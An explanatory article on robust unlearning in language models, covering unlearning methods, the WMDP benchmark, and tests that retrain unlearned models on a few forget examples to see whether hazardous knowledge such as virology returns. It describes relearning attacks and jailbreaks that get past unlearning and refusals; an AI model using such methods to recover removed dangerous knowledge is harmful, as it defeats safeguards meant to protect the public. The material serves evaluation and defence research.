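# Robust unlearning: testing whether forgotten knowledge returns after brief retraining

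## Unlearning and the problem of hidden knowledge

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest of what it learned. It began as a response to privacy law. As Lizzo and Heck recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), early researchers wanted to delete particular training records from deployed systems so exactly that nobody could tell the result from a model retrained without those records. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the material to remove has expanded to include copyrighted books and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

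Robust unlearning is stricter because it requires the knowledge to be absent from the model, not just from its answers. Researchers test this by briefly retraining the model on a few examples of what it should have forgotten and measuring how much of the rest comes back.

### Loss, fine-tuning and the two sets

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training loss for one token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a children's story reads "The fox ran into the dark forest". If the model gave "forest" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is 0.69 nats; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats. The average loss over many tokens is the standard measure of how badly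 a model predicts a body of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower this average. Fine-tuning is a short run of further training on a finished model, using a small, chosen body of text.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained small models on simple children's stories and tried to remove what the models learned from stories about woods. Their forget set was every story containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or a plural of these, a fifth of the training data. All the other stories made up the retain set. The forget loss is the average loss on forget stories held back from training, and the retain loss is the same average on held-back retain stories. Good unlearning raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss where it was in the original model, before unlearning. Even here, a model learns some of the same things from both sets.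 It can also learn about foxes, English grammar and how stories end from a story about a fox in a forest, and the unlearned model still needs all of that.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training uses gradient descent: for each weight, it computes which direction would reduce the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. Gradient ascent does the same calculation on the forget set and moves each weight the opposite way, in the hope of undoing the original training. Alone, it wrecks the model, so most researchers add a term that keeps the retain loss low. The combination usually goes by the name gradient difference:

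L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, λ sets how much the retain set counts, and training minimizes L. Because the forget loss has a minus sign and a prediction loss has no upper limit, L has no lower limit, and training can keep making predictions on the forget set worse long after this is useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named the result catastrophic collapse. Models that collapse in this way produce gibberish. They worked with TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of the authors, both gradient ascent and gradient difference reached their best forgetting at the sixth training step and then deteriorated badly.

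Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the same paper's repair. It compares the probability p that the current model gives to a forget example with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it, and minimises

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant that the researcher picks. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which starts at 1 when the two models agree and shrinks as p falls. With β = 1, an example that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02, and training mostly leaves it alone. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic-regression model Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps,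 and NPO only with the logarithm of that number. The brake makes NPO much more stable. It also responds to output probability and nothing else, so it eases off whether the weights have lost the fact or merely stopped producing it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations at a chosen layer. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent text at each layer. According to Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, RMU trains the model to map the activations for forget text to a randomly drawn vector and to leave the activations for other text unaltered. The later layers then receive little usable information when a forbidden subject comes up. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes this disturbance as unstructured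 because it ignores which features carry the targeted knowledge and which merely overlap with those features.

Data filtering avoids the problem because the developer deletes the forget set from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. This model serves as a reference for true absence of the knowledge, and Cloud and colleagues call filtering a gold standard for unlearning. But Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that retraining a large language model from scratch is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. A filter also has to find everything relevant, and current filters rely on simple heuristics and blacklists. A keyword list is easy to write for the children's stories but not for virology.

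### Two aims, and a benchmark for one of them

In privacy work, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned model matches the reference model. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues tested statistically whether the two models' outputs on the forget set follow the same distribution, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. An unlearned model also fails if it does worse than the reference model. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained classifiers of celebrity faces without 100 of the pictures of one person. Those models still misclassified only 15.3% of the missing pictures, because they had seen other pictures of the same face. An unlearned model that got every one of them wrong might show an attacker which pictures someone had asked to delete.

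Safety work aims to remove a capability, so matching the reference model matters less. Knowing less than the reference model does no harm in itself, and matching it is not enough if that model can work out the dangerous answer from the retain set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for this kind of unlearning on the grounds that users can get past a model's trained refusals with certain prompts (jailbreaks), but even then the model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks.

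Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is a public set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The first version of the paper counted 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668. To measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it, experts wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, and the team removed items that specialists flagged as sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge useful for an attack, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help with one, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to put them together. Unlearning is done on a corpus of related papers and documents, without access to the questions, so it has to generalise from that corpus to the whole subject. WMDP is still in regular use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026)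 tests on it, with Wikipedia text as the retain set and NPO and RMU among the baselines.

Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method alongside the benchmark. In its first version, CUT, they computed the target direction for the activations from the difference between prompts describing a novice and an expert, rather than choosing it at random. CUT lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

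They also tested whether the knowledge was still in the model. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps had extracted nothing from the unlearned version after 2,500, though the team tried only one prompt from each of the two subjects. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the information. But none of these checks changed the model's weights, as someone with fine-tuning access could.

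### The Harry Potter model

A model's test score can drop because knowledge has left its weights (removed knowledge) or because the knowledge is still there but the model no longer expresses it (hidden knowledge), and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The best-known early demonstration involves "Who's Harry Potter", a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released in 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available chatbot from Meta, on Harry Potter text in which generic content replaced details particular to the books. They then had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the Potter world the model showed when continuing passages about it. The unlearned model's Familiarity score was 77% lower than the original's.

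Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran a wider set of tests on the same model. Some of the forgetting persisted. The unlearned model's familiarity stayed below the original's in Spanish and Russian, though the original also did poorly in those languages, and jailbreak prompts raised familiarity only modestly. But on two-option trivia questions most of the gap between the models disappeared, and on short-answer trivia questions the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Probes recovered the answers to easy questions from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's.

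Lynch and colleagues attribute this to how Familiarity is scored. Text full of Potter-specific terms scores highly, and the fine-tuning had discouraged the model from producing such terms, so the metric measured nearly the same thing as the training objective. A model can learn to stop writing like the books and still be able to answer questions about them. The fine-tuning also lowered Familiarity with some neighbouring subjects, including English mythology, while leaving much of the Potter knowledge it was supposed to remove.

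### From relearning time to two examples

Trivia questions and probes find hidden knowledge only if the researcher chooses the right ones. Retraining needs less guesswork. A small change to the weights may be enough to bring back knowledge that is merely hidden, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it again from whatever material it gets, at about the pace of a model that never had it.

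Golatkar and colleagues used this reasoning on image classifiers before anybody applied it to chatbots. They defined relearn time as the number of passes over the forgotten images that a model needs before its loss on them reaches a fixed threshold. When they used a form of gradient ascent to make a model forget one celebrity out of ten, its error rates matched the reference model's, at 100% on the forgotten person, 0% on the retained training pictures, and 18.4% on the test set. Yet the model relearned the forgotten face very quickly. Their own methods, which add noise to the weights, gave relearn times closer to the reference model's but caused more errors on the people the model should have kept.

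Lynch and colleagues applied the idea to the Harry Potter model. They fine-tuned both it and the original model on excerpts from the first three books, using 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in another (roughly 1% and 10% of the whole series). After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's Familiarity was close to that of the original before retraining, but still below that of the retrained original. This is weaker evidence than the trivia result, because a tenth of the series teaches any model a good deal about Harry Potter, and the experiment cannot separate recovered knowledge from what the model learned from the excerpts.

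Sheshadri and colleagues largely answered that objection by retraining on only two examples. They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B, using RMU and a variant of gradient ascent. They then drew two examples at random from the forget set, trained on that pair for up to 20 steps, and recorded the best WMDP score at steps 5, 10 and 20. Two documents could hardly contain the answers to a thousand-question exam, yet scores rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points. For the two standard methods, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and the original model. After gradient ascent, biology accuracy recovered fully, reaching 63.0% compared with 62.5% in the original model.

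The same paper tested latent adversarial training as a countermeasure. During unlearning, an adversary perturbs the model's activations to elicit the forgotten text, and the model trains to resist these perturbations. This lowered the figure to 59.9%, so anyone with two documents could still close more than half the gap. All the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The term "robust unlearning" comes from this group of papers. Lynch and colleagues used it in a title in February 2024. Cloud and colleagues, who credit the term to Sheshadri and colleagues, gave the definition that fits best here, which is training models that lack the internal mechanisms or knowledge for a task, rather than models that merely perform poorly on it. The early studies had no common scale. One counted passes over the data, another used GPT-4's grades and a third used exam accuracy, so their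 results cannot be compared directly. Later work compares the forget loss after brief retraining with that of the original model.

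## How the measure is defined and calculated

Comparing forget losses is a practical substitute for a stricter test that nobody can run on a real language model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define the stricter test in information-theoretic terms. Several oddities of the practical measure can be understood only from that definition.

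### What it would mean for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger's example is the fact that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. In an imagined second world, the WHO was founded in 1949 and all the training text gives that year. Developers in each world train a model and then apply the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the two sets of weights which world each came from. The weights will still differ because training involves chance, but the differences won't depend on the year.

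In symbols, let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after the original training (which depend on Y), and U the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the unlearned weights reduces one's uncertainty about the answer. With two equally likely years, that uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. So I lies somewhere between 0, when the weights give no clue to the year, and 0.69, when they settle it.

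The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and an unlearning method shouldn't remove that kind of inference. But general knowledge doesn't help them choose between 1948 and 1949 as the founding year.

A model with no information about the year should give each of the two options a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Suppose that after unlearning the model gives 1948, the right answer, a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats. The same method would have made the model avoid 1949 if the right answer had been 1949. Anyone who knows how the method works can therefore recover the year by picking the option the model avoids, so the mutual information is close to its maximum despite the high loss. Gradient ascent pushes models in this direction, so a very high forget loss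 straight after unlearning is poor evidence of removal.

Mutual information is a property of the whole process, averaged over all the worlds in which it might run, but a tester has only one world and one model. Deeb and Roger therefore use many facts in place of many worlds. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, test it on other, unrelated ones, and take the accuracy as a rough guide to I. High accuracy is conclusive evidence that information remains. For example, if a recovery attempt gets two-option questions right 90% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the mutual information is at least 0.37 nats per question, over half the maximum. Accuracy near chance gives no comparable upper bound, because it shows only that one attempt failed. In that case, Deeb and Roger conclude only that the mutual information is "probably low".

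### The robust unlearning score, step by step

Cloud and colleagues measure loss where Deeb and Roger measure accuracy. Their robust unlearning score takes five steps:

1. Measure the original model's loss on held-out forget text.
2. Apply the unlearning method.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on k examples from the forget set, and keep measuring the held-out forget loss along the way.
4. Take the lowest loss that the model reaches.
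5. Subtract the loss from step 1.

As a formula,

S = min over t of L_forget(θ_t) − L_forget(θ_original)

where θ_t stands for the weights after t steps of retraining. The result is in nats per token. A score of zero means that brief retraining brought the model all the way back to its old performance on forget text. For the children's stories, k was 64, the original forget loss was about 1.47 nats, and Cloud and colleagues trained at least five models in each setting.

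The numbers in the next table are invented. The table compares three unlearning methods applied to the same original model, which has a forget loss of 2.60 nats, and shows how much higher each unlearned model's losses are than the original's.

| Invented method | Forget loss right after unlearning | After 5 retraining steps | After 10 | After 20 | Score | Retain loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
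| A | +2.50 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.47 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| C | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.75 | +0.70 | 0.70 | +0.65 |

Before retraining, A looks three times as good as B. Afterwards A has almost nothing left, while B has kept half of its effect. Real methods change places in the same way. When Cloud and colleagues labelled every forget story correctly, RMU produced the highest forget loss straight after unlearning, but retraining undid most of that, and the model trained on filtered data proved the most robust. (Method C is a special case, and its high score is misleading.)

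The loss must be measured on held-out text because any model can memorize 64 stories. Its loss on those stories would drop whether or not it had kept any knowledge of forests.

Taking the lowest loss favours whoever is trying to recover the knowledge. A model trained repeatedly on a few examples tends to improve on the whole subject at first and then overfit, improving on those examples while getting worse at everything else. With Method B, the model overfits between steps 10 and 20. A tester who looked only at step 20 would report 0.47 and mistake the overfitting for successful unlearning, whereas someone who wanted the knowledge would stop at step 10. The minimum is slightly biased, since the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be a little too low. Deeb and Roger accept the same bias in their version, where they record accuracy after each of six passes over the retraining facts and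 report the best.

### The choice of baseline

The original model is a convenient baseline because every unlearning experiment already has one. With this baseline, the score measures how much worse the model predicts the forget text than the original did, rather than how close it is to never having seen the text. A reference model trained from scratch without that text would better show what true absence looks like, but it requires an extra training run.

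The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the unlearned model gets extra training on forget text and the original doesn't. During retraining, a model also learns things unrelated to recovery, such as the style and layout of the documents, and these would help the original too. Suppose that the same 20 steps lowered the original model's loss in the invented example from 2.60 to 2.54 nats. Against this retrained baseline, A's score becomes 0.14 and B's 0.46. Every score rises by 0.06, so the ranking doesn't change. With the untouched baseline, a model that has lost some knowledge can therefore still score zero if it has made up the difference by learning the style.

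Choosing "the original" takes care when a model has an unusual training history. Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues propose, confines what a model learns from chosen tokens to one region of the network, which the developer then deletes. This makes the model worse in general. After retraining, its forget loss on the children's stories was higher than the RMU model's, but this apparent advantage disappeared when Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general degradation. They compare the routed model with itself before the deletion, so the score excludes harm from the unusual training but still includes harm from the deletion.

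### How damage passes for unlearning

Method C has the highest score in the invented table but is the worst of the three. Suppose it only adds random noise to all the weights. The model then predicts all text worse, including the forget text, and retraining on a few forget examples isn't enough to repair it. The last column shows this general damage: C's retain loss has risen by 0.65 nats, nearly as much as its forget loss, so only the remaining 0.05 could be specific to the forget set. For B, the same subtraction leaves 0.37.

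Subtracting the increase in retain loss from the increase in forget loss corrects only roughly for general damage to the model. Damage can easily affect technical prose more than simple prose, or the reverse, and then the difference reflects the texts as well as the unlearning method. The subtraction does lower the scores of severely damaged models, such as those that gradient ascent reduces to gibberish, which would otherwise score very well. Both losses should come from the model after retraining, because training on a few forget examples can itself disturb the rest of the model.

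Sample stories from Cloud and colleagues show the difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that is damaged. They gave several models the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree". The filtered model, which had never trained on forest stories, continued in decent English but treated the oak as a person named Bob who was sent to the store to buy thread. The routed model, after the deletion, produced sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." Both models would do badly at predicting a real story about an oak, but only the filtered model's errors look like what one would expect from missing knowledge of trees. On an opening unrelated to trees, the routed model's stories were easier to follow, though they still had broken sentences.

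### A worked example from virology

The same paper applies the score to a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, and to virology, a subject closer to the safety concern. Cloud and colleagues trained this model on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. They added roughly half of the biology forget set from the WMDP benchmark to ensure that the training data included some virology. During training they routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small part of the first eight layers.

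They deleted that part and trained the model on ordinary FineWeb-Edu text for 32 steps to repair some of the damage. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two examples from the WMDP biology forget set, as Sheshadri and colleagues had done, and recorded the lowest loss on held-out text. The original losses in the table below are the published totals minus the published increases.

| Held-out text | Original loss | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
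|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The robust unlearning score is 0.182 nats. This is easier to interpret as a change in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among. A difference in loss, in nats, corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. The model's perplexity on virology text rose by about 20%, from 13.4 to 16.1, which is a ratio of e^0.182. Its perplexity on general text rose by about 3%, from 18.6 to 19.2.

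The middle column shows why nobody should quote a forget loss by itself. Immediately after the deletion, the loss on virology had risen by 1.687 nats, but the loss on ordinary web pages had risen by more, so the model was broken overall. Evidence that the deletion had affected virology in particular appeared only after the repair restored general performance.

The share of the unlearning that survived retraining can't be calculated from the published table, because the denominator should be the increase in virology loss after repair, and the table doesn't give the loss at that point. Dividing 0.182 by 1.687 gives 11%, but this figure also includes the effect of the 32 repair steps. The virology loss fell by 1.505 nats in total, partly because repair on general text restored the model's ability to handle English and partly because of retraining on the two virology examples.

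Cloud and colleagues also worried that the deletion might only have made the model less likely to produce the 20 routed tokens. They therefore recalculated the loss without those tokens. The score barely changed, at 0.171, so the effect extends well beyond those tokens.

Subtracting the 0.032 rise on general text from 0.182 leaves 0.150 nats, which is a modest effect, and the table has no error bars. The repair also used about 4.2 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples, so some of the gap may come from this difference in training rather than from what the deletion removed. A fairer comparison would retrain the model equally on both kinds of text. The result supports the claim that gradient routing makes virology harder to recover from two examples, but it doesn't show that the model's virology knowledge is gone.

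### Recovery rate

Deeb and Roger report their results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Deeb and Roger measure both models' accuracy on facts that neither model saw during retraining. If the unlearned model gets 72% of them right and the original gets 80%, the rate is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. The original gets the same retraining because some of the improvement is unrelated to recovery. For example, they unlearn facts using plain sentences but retrain and test with multiple-choice questions, and practice with that format could help any model.

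The low end of the recovery rate is misleading because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the retrained original model scores 80%, complete removal gives a recovery rate of about 0.31, not zero. Deeb and Roger tested how well a model scores after retraining when it has no prior knowledge to recover. They invented a list of people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birth years right. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing would put complete removal near zero.

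Accuracy and loss also measure different things. Most of the tokens in a virology paper are grammar and ordinary words, so averaging the loss over all of them dilutes the effect of the facts. Suppose that one token in twenty carries the specialist knowledge and that the whole increase of 0.182 nats falls on those tokens. The loss on each would rise by about 3.6 nats, which means the model gives the right token about a fortieth of its former probability. If the increase is instead spread evenly over the text, it may reflect little more than an unfamiliar style. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a set of questions would distinguish them. However, questions are scarce, while loss uses every token of the held-out text. Deeb and Roger test on 157 questions at a time, with two different splits, and calculate a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

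Some papers report how far accuracy rises during retraining, without comparing it to the original model's accuracy. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, defines an "accuracy gap" against the original model but in practice calculates it from accuracy before and after relearning. In its example, accuracy rises from 29.3% to 30.6%, a gap of 1.3 points. This gap depends heavily on where the model starts. A model that climbs from 25% to 45% has a larger gap than one that climbs from 40% to 50%, even though it ends up knowing less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) acknowledges this problem and addresses it by saving a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, retraining every copy, and comparing those that had almost the same forget accuracy before retraining and a similar loss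 on Wikipedia text. In such pairs, the copy with the larger gap also has the higher final accuracy.

### Speed of relearning

The older approach is to measure relearn time, or how much fine-tuning it takes for the knowledge to return, as Golatkar and colleagues did with their image classifiers. Deeb and Roger mainly object that such measures have no reliable baseline. If the knowledge returns after fifty steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the model had retained the knowledge or learned it afresh. Some defences also slow fine-tuning, which lengthens relearn time without removing any knowledge.

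The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking of the same two models. In the invented table, if recovery means coming within 1.0 nat of the original forget loss, method B counts as recovered before retraining begins, while A needs five steps, so A looks more robust. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, A recovers by step 20 and B never does, so B looks more robust.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid the threshold by adding up the whole relearning curve. Their relearning convergence delay is, in practice,

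RCD = Σ (t = 0 to K) [ error after t steps − lowest achievable error ]

where the error, which can be a loss or the share of wrong answers, is that on the forget set itself. A large total means slow relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), they prove that the total cannot exceed the starting excess loss multiplied by the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the bowl. A long narrow valley has a high condition number and is slow to descend. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so the proof motivates the measure more than it justifies it.

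Because the sum begins at step zero, a method can get a high total from a large initial loss that vanishes quickly. In the invented table, the four columns of forget loss add up to 3.38 for A and 2.19 for B, so the sum ranks A above B, the reverse of their order under the robust unlearning score. The sum may suit someone who cares about the total effort of relearning. It is less suited to testing whether the knowledge is still there, because A gets the higher total even though its knowledge has almost completely returned.

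Damage to the model also inflates this measure. In Tran and Woo's experiments with image classifiers, an existing method called SalUn had a high convergence delay, but its accuracy on the retained training images was 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the reference model. The measure also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With plain gradient descent, the additions that Tran and Woo propose gave high delays. When they moved to an image generator and the more elaborate optimizer Adam, the same additions lowered the delay, from 538 to 517 on top of one existing method and from 530 to 507 on top of SalUn. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam's behavior. They tested only image models, so the rankings may not carry over to text.

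### Scores against a reference model

Relearning speed alone has no baseline, so some tests compare the unlearned model with a reference model. The Anamnesis Index, described in the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), is the time the unlearned model needs to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy, divided by the time the reference model needs. A value near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compares whole relearning curves. It trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five passes and compares its accuracy after each pass with that of the reference model. Held-out data matters less because both models learn from the same examples.

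In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators forget a class of pictures, then compared how fast they relearned it with how fast a reference model learned it. The reference model had never seen that class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unlearned model was slower than the reference, which they took as a sign of real forgetting. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it was faster, so the same method had left some of the forgotten data in the weights. The slower relearning on MNIST may partly reflect damage to the model, though, because complete forgetting would only leave it knowing as little about the digit as the reference did.

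*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) uses a Normalized Forgetting Score, which is near 0 when the unlearned model performs on the forgotten data like the original model and near 1 when it performs like the reference model. That score involves no retraining, but one can scale the robust unlearning score similarly by dividing it by the score that a reference model gets after the same retraining, so that 100% matches the reference. If the reference model in the invented example were 0.50 nats above the original, method A would score 16%, B 80% and C 140%. A score so far above 100% may mean that unlearning damaged the model.

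This is probably the most informative measure when a reference model exists. The large models that motivate the safety work rarely have one, and most studies have to work without one.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test that retrains every unlearned model on 50 forget documents under identical settings. The results are meant only to rank the methods at that level of effort, on the grounds that a stronger attempt would recover more from all of them. Robust unlearning scores need the same caution, because a score of 0.2 nats after two examples is not equivalent to the same score after 64 stories.

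### What low and high scores support

A score near zero is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, since a few examples are unlikely to have taught it from scratch. This inference fails if the examples taught the model the tested knowledge, a problem called leakage. Without leakage, one successful recovery is enough to conclude that the knowledge was hidden, even if many other attempts on the same model fail.

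A high score supports much less. If the retain loss has risen along with the forget loss, the score may reflect nothing but damage. If the retain loss has stayed put, the score shows that this particular retraining did not bring the knowledge back, and a different one still might. Deeb and Roger build this into their statement of the goal, which is to find the unlearning method U that solves

min over U of max over attacks of E[ accuracy on the test facts after the attack ]

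where an attack is any attempt to recover the test facts from the unlearned weights and the retraining facts, and E is the average over different ways of splitting the facts. The maximum runs over every possible attack, while an experimenter tries one, or a few. The best attack would do at least as well as any of these, so a measured recovery rate is a lower limit on what someone could recover. In the same way, a robust unlearning score is an upper limit on how well the unlearning would hold.

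Deeb and Roger describe a case where the score could be high even though every test fact is still in the weights. Retraining on some facts helps recover others because most methods seem to hide all the facts in much the same way, so undoing this for a few undoes it for the rest. If a method instead hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on one group might not recover the test facts.

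## Retraining tests on pretrained language models

Most retraining tests have used finished models, with the unlearning method applied after the original training. The outcome depends on how the model first learned the facts and on what the retraining examples contain. Facts from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of general text, have usually come back almost completely. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report some better results and some failures, but they retrain on such different material that few of their numbers are comparable.

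### Separate facts for retraining and testing

Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out leakage. They start with a list of facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing when Pac-Man came out. They apply the unlearning method to the whole list, then split it at random into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. A model can't work out the facts in V from those in T, so if retraining on T brings back the right answers on V, the facts in V must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

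They cut each list into five equal parts, used four as T (628 facts) and the fifth as V (157 facts), then repeated the experiment with a different fifth and averaged the two accuracies. Sheshadri and colleagues had used just two documents. With ordinary documents on one subject, a larger retraining set makes the recovery attempt stronger but also leaks more of the test. Independent facts avoid this trade-off because learning some of them does not teach the others.

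The experiment used four lists:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Exam questions from five other groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
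| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Exam questions from MMLU |

For MMLU, the split follows the subject groups, with four groups in T and one in V. WMDP needed the most work because many of its questions overlap (two ask about the purpose of the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee) and others use the same template to test the same skill. Deeb and Roger filtered aggressively, keeping only 785 of 3,260 questions, and they acknowledge that most of the discarded ones were not really duplicates.

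This design can only test the removal of facts, because a skill such as writing code would be very hard to divide into parts that don't help one another.

### Facts from pretraining come back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer. Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on plain sentences that state each of the wrong options, such as that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978.

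To keep general damage small, Deeb and Roger tuned the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value. A model that starts at 60%, for example, could fall no lower than 57%.

Before retraining, RMU and gradient difference looked successful because they greatly reduced accuracy on the forget set. Random Incorrect Answer reduced it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for every method and all three pretrained datasets, with recovery rates above 88%. Guessing inflates these rates a little, but most of the knowledge was still in the models. If the retrained original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would fall to about 83% once chance is subtracted.

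Deeb and Roger also tested the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and retraining recovered most of its lost accuracy too. A poor reimplementation of RMU is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The 5% limit did not explain it either, because knowledge often returned even after much stronger unlearning.

The wording of the unlearning data also affected which method did better. Gradient difference did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was only related to the tested facts. Deeb and Roger take this as a sign that RMU generalizes more. A developer who wants to remove virology knowledge will have papers about virology rather than a list of exam questions, so unlearning on related text is closer to real use.

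### Facts from fine-tuning may be easier to remove

Random Birthdays gave a different result. Llama 3 could not have known the birth years of invented people such as Aidan Li, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. They then applied the unlearning methods and retrained the model as before. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods came close to the result expected from complete removal on this test.

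Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This would fit how the unlearning methods work. During pretraining, a fact like the date of a coronation appears in many documents, in different wordings and next to related facts. The model learns the invented birthdays in one short fine-tuning run after pretraining, from a few sentences each, and gradient ascent on similar sentences may roughly undo that run. RMU only disturbs the activations for forget text, and a fact can remain in the model despite that disturbance, however the model learned it.

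The comparison is weakened, though, because birthdays differ from the other facts in kind as well as in when the model learned them. A model can use general knowledge of 20th-century history to rule out some dates for an event without remembering the date itself, but no general knowledge helps with a random birth year. This difference could explain some of the gap. A cleaner experiment would teach the same facts to one model in pretraining and to another in fine-tuning.

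In an earlier version of the preprint, a few names mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names, and the recovery mostly disappeared for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer. They used only one fine-tuned dataset and leave open how far the finding generalizes.

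Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, which is a reason to distrust benchmarks such as TOFU. TOFU fine-tunes a model on biographies of invented authors, then tests whether a method can make the model forget them. A method could do well on this test and still only hide what a model learned about viruses in pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts.

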